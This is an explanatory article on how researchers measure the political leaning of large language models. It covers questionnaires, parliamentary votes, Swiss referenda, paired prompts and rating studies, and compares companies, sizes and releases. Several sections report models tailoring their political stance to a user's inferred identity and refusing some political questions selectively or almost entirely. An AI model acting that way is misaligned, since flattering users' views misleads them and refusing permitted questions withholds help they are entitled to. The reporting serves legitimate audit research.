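# Political leaning in large language models: differences between companies, open-weight families, sizes and releases

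## What does it mean for a language model to have a political stance?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI) run on such models. Some users ask them about taxes, abortion or candidates for office, and the answers often favour one side. Researchers call the average direction of those answers the model's political leaning. Each measurement of it applies to one model at one time. Anyone relying on the result should therefore know that it may not hold for a larger model from the same company, the next version, or the same product a month later.

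### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build these models in stages, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) outlines for political scientists. The first is pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. After each round of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common in its training text. For the same reason, a base model does not express a single political view. It tends to match the politics of the text it is given, whether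 that is a socialist pamphlet or a conservative sermon.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on prompts paired with good responses, and it learns to respond to questions in general. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough for a model to follow instructions that weren't in its training data. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model generates four to nine answers to each prompt, and human annotators rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts.

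Political judgement is unavoidable here. Annotators who compare two answers about abortion need some idea of what a good answer looks like, including whether the assistant should take a side, set out both or decline to answer. So do the people who write the annotators' guidelines. OpenAI publishes its rules for its models' behaviour in a "Model Spec", and Anthropic publishes a "constitution".

### The model and the product around it

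People rarely use a model on its own. The operator of a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. One instruction, such as "do not take sides on contested political questions", can change thousands of answers without changing the model's weights. Timoneda notes that a developer may also add a classifier that blocks some requests before they reach the model, or a filter that changes an answer before the user sees it. Outsiders can seldom tell which of these layers produced the behaviour they observe. It therefore helps to use "model" for the trained network, including its post-training, and "product" for everything the user deals with.

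The distinction matters for research because most audits send their questions through a programming interface (an API), which bypasses much of the product. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, tested the product itself. The group recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. It put every question to each participant's own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two judge models (language models that score another model's answers) rated each answer from −3, favouring the Democratic side, to +3, favouring the Republican side.

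ChatGPT almost never gives the same answer twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. They measured the gap between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the gap between answers given under the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. These results are preliminary and the effect is small, but two people can ask the same product the same question on the same day and get differently slanted answers. A test through the API would miss this because it has no user history.

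### Families, sizes, releases and snapshots

A family is a set of models that one developer issues under a common name, such as Meta's Llama. Each numbered version of Llama is a release. Meta issued Llama 3 in April 2024 in two sizes, with about 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024 with 8, 70 and 405 billion, and Llama 3.3 in December 2024 with 70 billion only. Each size of Llama 3.1 came as both a base model and a post-trained assistant, so the statement "Llama 3.1 leans left" could refer to any of six models.

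Llama is an open-weight family, which means that anyone can download the weights and run, freeze or alter them. A researcher who keeps the file can put the same questions to the same model years later. Most commercial models run on the company's servers, and the weights stay there. The nearest equivalent for these models is a snapshot, a fixed and dated copy that the developer keeps available. OpenAI, for example, offered programmers copies of GPT-4o dated 2024-05-13 and 2024-08-06, along with an undated name that it could switch to a newer copy. A snapshot is available only as long as the company chooses to run it. It also fixes only the model, so the company can still change other parts of the chat product.

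### Stance, leaning, even-handedness and refusal

Suppose that four models receive the question "Should the government limit how much landlords can raise the rent?" and answer as follows.

| Answer | Stance | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Limits let tenants stay in their homes." | For limits | No |
| "No. Limits discourage building and make shortages worse." | Against limits | No |
| "Supporters point to security for tenants, critics to the supply of housing. It depends on what you value." | None | Yes |
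| "I can't help with political questions." | None | Yes |

A stance is the position a model takes on one political question. A refusal is any answer that doesn't take a position, including a balanced survey of the arguments as well as a flat "I can't help". Timoneda makes the same distinction. Calling an answer a refusal isn't a criticism, and a balanced survey may be a good answer.

Refusals are worth recording because they can be selective. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers, in which the simulated users differed only in the political identity they revealed. On abortion, Google's Gemma never took a position, while Claude took one with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never with anyone else. Discarding refusals as missing data would hide most of the difference between these two systems. Refusals can also vary by language.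 Timoneda cites an earlier study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 percent of those asked in English.

Political leaning is the average direction of many stances on a stated scale. In the simplest scheme, a researcher scores each left-wing answer −1 and each right-wing answer +1. A model that gives seven left-wing and three right-wing answers to ten questions has a leaning of (−7 + 3)/10 = −0.4. This average does not show how the model answered any particular question, such as one about rents.

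Even-handedness is a different property from having a stance, and detecting it takes at least two requests. If one user asks for a speech in favour of rent limits and another asks for a speech against them, an even-handed model writes both with equal care or declines both. It may still have a stance. It could tell anyone who asks that rent limits are a good idea and also write an excellent speech against them. A model can also decline to state a view on rent limits but write a rousing speech for them and a weak, heavily qualified one against them, which is probably harder to notice. Anthropic's evaluation of its own models compares paired requests of this kind.

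### Left and right, and of where

Researchers commonly place answers on two axes. The economic axis runs from the left, which favors more redistribution, regulation and public ownership, to the right, which favors lower taxes and freer markets. The social axis runs from liberal or libertarian views, which leave matters such as drugs, sexuality and abortion largely to the individual, to conservative or authoritarian views, which give more weight to tradition, order and the enforcement of both. Researchers keep the axes separate because people combine economic and social views in every way. For example, a single left–right score would put a voter who wants higher taxes on the rich and stricter drug laws near the middle, which would hide both views.

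The political centre also depends on the country. In Britain, governments of both main parties have kept a tax-funded health service that everybody can use. In the United States, support for a comparable national system comes mainly from the left of the Democratic Party. A model that recommends such a system to everyone who asks is close to the centre of British politics but well to the left of the American centre. Some questions do not fit the economic axis at all. Catalan independence, one of the topics in Timoneda's experiment, has left-wing and right-wing parties on both sides. A claim that a model "leans left" is therefore incomplete without a midpoint, such as the zero of a questionnaire, the average voter in a named country, or the halfway point between two parties.

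### A regularity in answers

A language model's political stance is a tendency in its answers, and it does not require the model to believe anything. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model supports rent limits in nine out of ten fresh conversations, its stance is in favour of them. Whether the model has anything like conviction is a question for the philosophy of mind, and studies of political leaning do not depend on the answer.

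The regularity may however depend on who is asking. Timoneda expresses this with a formula for what the paper calls a system's speech regime:

$$\pi(e, s, \tau \mid u, t)$$

Here *e* is engagement (whether the system takes a position), *s* is the stance, and *τ* is what an answer conveys indirectly, for instance through the wording of a refusal. All three depend on *t*, the topic, and on *u*, the political identity that the system infers for the user. If *u* makes no difference, the expression reduces to π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *t*), and we can speak of the model's stance on a topic. At the other extreme, the system adopts whatever stance matches the user's politics. OpenAI's GPT came close to this on abortion, where it engaged with every simulated user and mirrored that user's views. The closest thing such a system has to a single stance is the answer it gives to a user who has revealed nothing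 about themselves.

### Four comparisons

People who call a model's politics stable or unstable may have any of four comparisons in mind. One is between companies, such as asking OpenAI's and xAI's models the same questions in the same week. Nearly everything about the two models differs, from the training text to the annotators' guidelines, so this comparison can hardly explain any gap it finds.

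A comparison between sizes is much better controlled. The 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 come from the same developer and release, and differ mainly in size. A comparison between releases can keep size fixed while the training changes, as with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3.

The last comparison is between answers given at different times under the same product name, with no new version number to alert the user to a change. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who reminded ChatGPT that it had previously responded to a political topic with "I can't help with that." This time it spent hours going through his ballot with him. OpenAI may have changed the product in between, but Johnson may also have worded his request differently, or the difference may have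 been ordinary variation between answers. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to ask the same question many times on both dates.

The result of one comparison does not determine the results of the others. For example, company A's model could stay to the left of company B's through every release while both moved steadily to the right. The ranking would stay the same, but scores from earlier releases would no longer describe the current models.

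### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for election information differ widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) surveyed 5,273 US adults in October 2026 and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, which is still roughly 20 million people. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares this with a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and attributes the difference to how the question is asked.

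Other surveys support this. In March, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 US adults about using chatbots to inform themselves on politics in general, without mentioning an election. About 56% said they never did this. The other 44% did, most often to check a claim or learn about a current issue. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) found that 15% of registered voters expected to seek political information from chatbots.

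British figures vary similarly. A survey just after the July 2024 general election, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), found that 9% of eligible voters had used chatbots for political information. Before the May 2026 Scottish election, *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% never used chatbots for election purposes and 7% had used one to help decide their vote. A poll that spring by the think tank Demos, reported by Local Government Lawyer, put use at 20% of UK adults, but it counted AI search as well as chatbots.

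Estimates of how many people language models reach depend heavily on whether AI search summaries are counted. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 13% of US adults got news from chatbots, while six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Many people may therefore read a model's account of a political question without going to a chatbot for it. Chatbot use is concentrated in a few products. *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which gives detailed results from the same survey, reports that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. A shift in ChatGPT's answers could therefore reach about seven times as many Americans as the same shift in Claude's.

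## How is a model's political leaning measured?

Researchers have not settled on a standard test of political leaning. Anthropic, which publishes its own test, says there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Some researchers give models questionnaires written for people. Others compare a model's votes with those of politicians, or examine what it writes when someone asks for help. These methods can produce different results for the same model.

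### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire from 2001 with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

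The website does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. The remaining statement, about restricting monopolies, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per economic statement, but moves the social score by only 0.47 per social statement. A few unstable answers can therefore shift a model's economic score noticeably.

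*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent and workable basis for large comparisons. It cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on a range of tests.

The main criticism of the Political Compass Test is that a choice a model makes only when instructed to is weak evidence of what ordinary users will see. This criticism goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), which found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. In 10 of them, the researchers had instructed the model to choose one of the four options. Without this instruction, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested, including three versions of GPT, never chose an option. Even the model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did not choose for about a quarter of the statements.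 In a sample of 100 answers without a choice, 63% argued both sides and only 6% declined to discuss the statement.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the opening question on two models. When they asked Mistral how it "perceives" each statement instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0. For both models, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the same compass. When the researchers asked for free text instead, such as a blog post with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement.

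Both models still fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings, so the direction of their leaning was more stable than their distance from the centre. Röttger and colleagues recommend making claims about how a model behaves in a particular use, rather than general claims about its values.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open-weight models, which means they trained them a little more on new texts. This often changed the models' compass scores, and politically neutral texts changed them about as often as political ones. Settings that control how randomly a model picks its words had little effect. Training a model to summarise scientific papers seems unlikely to change its political leaning, so the test is probably measuring something else as well.

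### One test in 300 configurations

Debevc and colleagues measured this sensitivity in eight open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. They gave each model the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations, which differed in language (14 in all), introductory text, wording of the instruction, and the order and labels of the answer options. They chose the configurations by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited sample evenly over the possible values of each factor. They repeated all the tests at three levels of compression, storing each weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits. People compress models this way to run them on cheaper hardware.

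To avoid run-to-run noise, the researchers did not sample answers. They read off the probability *p* that the model gave to each option *o* of each statement *q*, and combined these with the reconstructed scoring weights *w*:

$$C = \sum_{q}\sum_{o} p_{q,o}\, w_{q,o}$$

The result *C* is the score that the model would receive on average if it took the test many times in that configuration.

Most models leaned left and libertarian, and the larger ones did so more clearly. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, stayed at the centre, but a model can score there without having moderate views. A model that always picks the first option, normally "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, and so looks authoritarian. To cancel out habits of this kind, Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options and labels in turn. As a result, a model that ignores the statements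 scores zero and looks centrist.

One measure is the share of statements for which a model's most probable answer points towards the left-libertarian corner. A model whose answers don't depend on the statements scores 0.50.

| Model | Economic statements | Social statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
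| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Gemma 3 1B looks centrist because its answers are close to random, and random answers average out near the centre. In both families, the measured left lean rises consistently with model size. Larger models may lean further left, or they may respond to the statements more reliably, which lets a lean show up. Compass scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

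Compression made little difference. It moved the measures of answer direction and strength by at most 0.05, and for the larger models it affected the compass score less than any other factor tested. Changing the language often moved that score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Compressed copies of these larger models will probably give much the same results as the full versions, although the study covers only two families.

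When the researchers also told the models to answer as centrists, Gemma 3 27B chose a "strongly" option for at most about a quarter of the statements, down from about 60%. The share of its answers that leaned left on the economy fell only from 0.71 to 0.64, and the libertarian share on social questions stayed at about 0.70. Milder answers move a compass score towards zero even when nearly all of them keep the same direction.

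### Voting advice applications and parliamentary votes

A voting advice application, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat or Switzerland's Smartvote, compares a person's answers to policy questions with the positions of parties or candidates. Researchers give a model the same questions and calculate which parties it matches. *Large Means Left* (2025) used this approach with German parties and found that models matched left-leaning ones best. The method compares models with actual parties on actual policies, but it uses only a few dozen questions, which the application's editors pick for one election in one country.

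A model's match with a party on a questionnaire also doesn't show which party it would recommend to somebody else. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, had a model advise German voters. It suggested the right-wing AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula did that matches voters to parties on the issues they care about. It hardly ever suggested the left-wing Die Linke or BSW, which combines left-wing economics with more conservative social views. Questionnaire results would lead us to expect the model to depart from the formula in the opposite direction.

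Parliamentary votes provide far more questions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish for *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They removed the introductory arguments, which might persuade a model, and asked each model to vote for or against the motions, with abstention also allowed on the Spanish ones. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. Rewording the instruction changed some votes, mainly in the smaller models, but not this pattern.

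Naming the party behind a motion could also change a model's vote. GPT-4o mini, for example, became less likely to support the same motion when Chen and colleagues attributed it to a right-wing party.

Measuring a model's agreement with parties mixes its political direction with its general tendency to say yes. A model that supports nearly every motion will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, whatever those motions contain. The same problem arises in reverse for a model that tends to say no, and this matters in Switzerland.

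### A questionnaire against real referenda

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models both a questionnaire and a series of real votes. The questionnaire was Smartvote's for the 2023 election to the Swiss National Council, the lower house of parliament. It has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler set aside eight questions about budgets, whose format didn't fit the analysis. The remaining answers count as 100 for "yes", 75 for "rather yes", 25 for "rather no" and 0 for "no". The agreement between a model and a party is

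$$\text{Agreement} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\overline{(a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{party}})^2}}{100^2}\right)$$

where the bar stands for an average over the questions and the party's members. If a model answers "yes" to a question and a member answers "rather yes", they differ by 25 and the agreement is 93.75. If one answers "yes" and the other "no", it is zero.

Barmettler compared 66 models from 27 families with 184 elected members of parliament. All 66 fell within a narrow region to the left of the average member. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP). For many models, however, agreement did not decline steadily from left to right, usually because they agreed most with the Green Liberals.

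Barmettler then checked whether the models' characteristics predicted their position. Neither country of origin nor having open weights made a detectable difference (p = 0.87 for both). Of 12 pairs of earlier and later versions, six moved one way and six the other.

That last result does not show that new versions keep the politics of old ones. Barmettler tested only whether versions tend to move in a common direction, and the split would also be even if all 12 had changed substantially, half in each direction. The test was also weak, because even if each newer version had a three-in-four chance of moving in one particular direction, 12 pairs would reveal that tendency only about 39% of the time.

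For the second part, Barmettler gave nine flagship models the official information booklets that Swiss voters received for 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. The models had to answer "yes" or "no", and Barmettler compared their answers with each party's official recommendation. The main comparison used the short German summary of each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these questions, which left eight models.

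To compare Smartvote with the referenda, Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation between a party's position and its agreement with the model. The correlation is −1 if agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 if it rises with every step. The mean over the eight models was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008, the lowest value this test can give with eight models), and the correlation was higher on the referenda for all eight models.

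Most models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party, so the figure of +0.34 doesn't mean that they voted with the right. None of the eight referendum correlations was significant by itself. The main change was a loss of agreement with the left, of 37 points for the Social Democrats against 6 for the centre-right FDP. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict which side it favoured in the referenda (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55), but with eight models the test could have detected only a very strong relationship.

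Two of the models voted "no" almost regardless of the proposal. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 and Mistral Large on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where it was the conservative choice, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, which is plausible for Grok because it rarely voted yes in any of the four national languages. Mistral, however, voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh (where it also refused 42% of the questions). A political preference for the status quo should not depend so heavily on the language, so part of Mistral's record may be a habit of producing the German word "Nein".

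### Do the answer formats explain the difference?

The difference in results could come from the answer scale, since Smartvote offers four answers and a referendum only two. Barmettler argues that a cruder scale lowers agreement with every party but cannot reverse the order of the parties, while conceding that the effects of the scale cannot be fully separated from a real change in behaviour. The argument is reasonable if the recorded Smartvote answers are simply rounded to yes or no. But a model that may answer only yes or no might not give the rounded version of its earlier answer, and Röttger and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that it would. A more direct check would be to put the Smartvote questions to the same models with only two options.

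Chen and colleagues' results count against the simplest form of the objection. In two of the three countries, the models they tested had to answer "for" or "against", and the answers still leaned left, so restricting answers to two options is not enough to remove a left lean. This evidence is indirect because the models were older and mostly small.

How readily a model says yes is probably a bigger problem than the number of answer options. Barmettler notes that left-wing parties in Switzerland disproportionately recommend voting yes to change. A model that is reluctant to say yes will therefore agree with them less often in the referenda, even if it is no more conservative.

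Another possible explanation is that models recall the results, which would make them look centrist if centrist parties are often on the winning side. GPT-5.4 voted with the eventual majority in 47 of the 48 referenda, and its training text probably included news of many results. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the majority for votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes. The study is good evidence that a Smartvote score does not predict referendum votes, but weaker evidence that models are centrist in real decisions.

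### Open-ended writing

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) argues for testing free text as well, because it is closer to ordinary use and avoids acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement appears. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test built on realistic conversations for the same reason. That test excludes answers that use web search, although users who ask about current politics may well receive them.

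Free-text answers need a judge to classify them. A model can do this accurately when it only has to decide whether a text agrees with a statement. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human labels in 99% to 100% of cases. Slant is harder to judge when it lies in the choice of facts or in which argument comes last. The test procedure can also affect the result. Debevc and colleagues had Qwen 3 write out an answer before choosing an option, and its economic score was 0.33 points further left with its "thinking" mode on. Other settings also differed between the two modes, so the thinking may not be the cause.

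### Requests from opposing sides

Anthropic calls its even-handedness test "paired prompts". eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that the law weakens it. A judge model compares the two answers. If one is three full paragraphs and the other is a few bullet points, the pair fails. Anthropic also scores whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses.

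Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, because the choice of judge affects the scores. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that it had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, and that GPT-5's results differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

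Even a perfect judge would leave the model's stance unmeasured, because paired requests never ask for it.

### Ratings by people

People can also rate a model's answers directly. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans gave 208,152 ratings of AI answers on 20 disputed issues. The prompts came from Reddit posts, many of them heated. Participants gave their own position on the issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had produced it.

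The researchers count an answer as neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides in equal measure. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval that an answer *y* receives from the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first discard every answer that could be improved for one side at no cost to the other. From the remaining set *P* they choose the one with the smallest gap:

$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y \in P} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

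The two-step procedure matters because a balanced answer isn't always the best one available. Grok's ordinary answers scored 0.61 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives, but for nearly all of them, another answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. GPT's ordinary answers leaned liberal, scoring 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives, yet conservatives liked them about as much as Grok's. An answer that GPT wrote to a fixed format, with a paragraph for each side, scored 0.69 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives.

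Approval ratings don't measure accuracy, and some people object to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-sided answer than for an answer that took the conservative position. A survey of this size is also expensive to repeat every time a company updates a model.

### Which midpoint?

The methods above use four different standards of neutrality. The simplest is a score of zero on the Political Compass, but the average person in a given country might not score zero, and Debevc and colleagues point out that the issues that divide voters have changed since 2001. The second is public opinion, as measured by surveys. The third is the position of a parliament, though the result can depend on how models are compared with its members. The 66 models Barmettler tested were to the left of the average member of the Swiss parliament, but on a map of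 the members' answers, the party groups nearest to them were the Green Liberals and Die Mitte, both close to the centre. The fourth is equal treatment, which does not require a political centre.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured political leaning depends on the method used. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave it and five other models the Political Compass Test, scored as an average from −2 to +2. They also asked the models 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. Together with the paired requests, these tests give three results for the same model.

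| Midpoint | Result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the Political Compass | Between −1.10 and −1.18 on a scale from −2 to +2 (Törnberg and Schimmel) | Clearly left |
| Halfway between Democrats and Republicans | Closer to Democrats on roughly 60% of questions (Törnberg and Schimmel) | Somewhat Democratic |
| Equal treatment of both sides | Even-handed in 94% of cases (Fortune) | Close to neutral |

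These results are compatible because stance and even-handedness are separate properties. Stray and colleagues argue that there is no good reason to call either a test's zero point or the distribution of public opinion neutral. It seems best to report the midpoint as part of every result.

### Which comparisons survive?

A model's answers can depend on who is asking as much as on any feature of the test. Törnberg and Schimmel found that all six of their models leaned left on three instruments when the user revealed nothing about themselves. When the user began with "As a conservative Republican", the share of answers closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points on the 500 most partisan survey questions, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans overall. A user who claimed to be a progressive Democrat moved the models much less, partly because their answers already leaned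 left. The left lean on questionnaires therefore applies to anonymous users and may not describe the answers that a user with known politics gets.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores, as long as every model takes the same test under the same conditions. Barmettler cites a 26-model audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores and the wording for under 2%. But a comparison based on a single wording can be misleading. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, Mistral had an economic score of −6.0 and GPT-3.5 had −1.5 when the wording used "perceives", a gap of 4.5 points. With a different wording for each, the scores were −3.6 and −3.2. A ranking is more trustworthy if it averages scores over many wordings and the gap between models is larger than the shifts caused by wording.

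The ranking may also depend on the user. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same compass score when the user was anonymous. With a conservative user, GPT-4o stayed left of centre at −0.50, while GPT-5 moved to +0.47.

Comparing different sizes of the same family makes sense only after checking that the smaller model responds to the questions at all. Comparing successive releases requires giving both models the same test, in the same languages and with the same wordings. Subtracting one paper's compass score from another's is not informative, since a difference of half a point could come entirely from the language of the questions.

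## Where do the models of different companies stand?

Nearly every comparison of commercial models puts them to the left of its chosen midpoint. Results are much less consistent on which company's model leans furthest. In June 2026 the Washington Post found OpenAI's model the most one-sided of six, but a few weeks later Swedish researchers found OpenAI's model the most neutral of six.

### Short answers to American questions

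The Post asked the six models about disputed American issues, such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy. It checked whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* notes that the newspaper used the companies' APIs, without personalisation, and limited each answer to 30 words.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed with 70% left-only answers. The left-only share was 50% for Arya (which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning ones in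 the other 7%.

The Post probably asked about 30 questions, since all of these percentages are rounded multiples of one thirtieth. If so, Claude and Grok were one answer apart, too small a difference to rank them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were about 22 answers apart, far too many to be due to chance.

A one-sided answer isn't always worse than one that gives both sides. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus. On the death penalty, though, the Post's categories do capture a real choice of side: GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against it, while most Americans have supported it for decades. Giving both sides also has drawbacks. When the models were asked about seizing new territory for the United States by force, only Gemini gave an argument for it.

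A year earlier, American readers had already put OpenAI and Google at opposite ends of the range of political slant. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and showed them, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. The readers compared the answers in pairs and judged which way they slanted. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements in total.

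*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in those of Elon Musk's xAI. On average, they couldn't distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral.

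Perceived slant can differ from actual slant, since a reader may object to an accurate statement. But Democrats saw much the same slant as Republicans did, so Republican grievance can hardly explain the result.

### Longer texts in Swedish

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested how models write about politics when asked for help with a text. They took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications, added 10 of their own, and combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech, a press release or a social media post. They wrote each request in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea, for a total of 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 overall.

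The researchers sent each request once, in Swedish, between 30 July and 12 August 2026, shortly before the Swedish election of 13 September. They set the models' randomness setting to zero. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts into five groups, from "only pro" to "only con", and put refusals in a sixth. Two people were to check a sample of 540 decisions, but they had not finished when the paper appeared.

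For each model, the table shows how many of the 107 proposals resulted in mainly one kind of text in the neutral version. "Mainly" means in at least half of the writing tasks.

| Model | Mainly texts that argue only for the proposal | Mainly neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest (5 May 2026) | 2 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 |
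| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 |

No model wrote mainly against any of the proposals. The phrasing of the requests probably explains much of this. One of the researchers' examples of a neutral request is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and most people given that assignment would argue for the euro.

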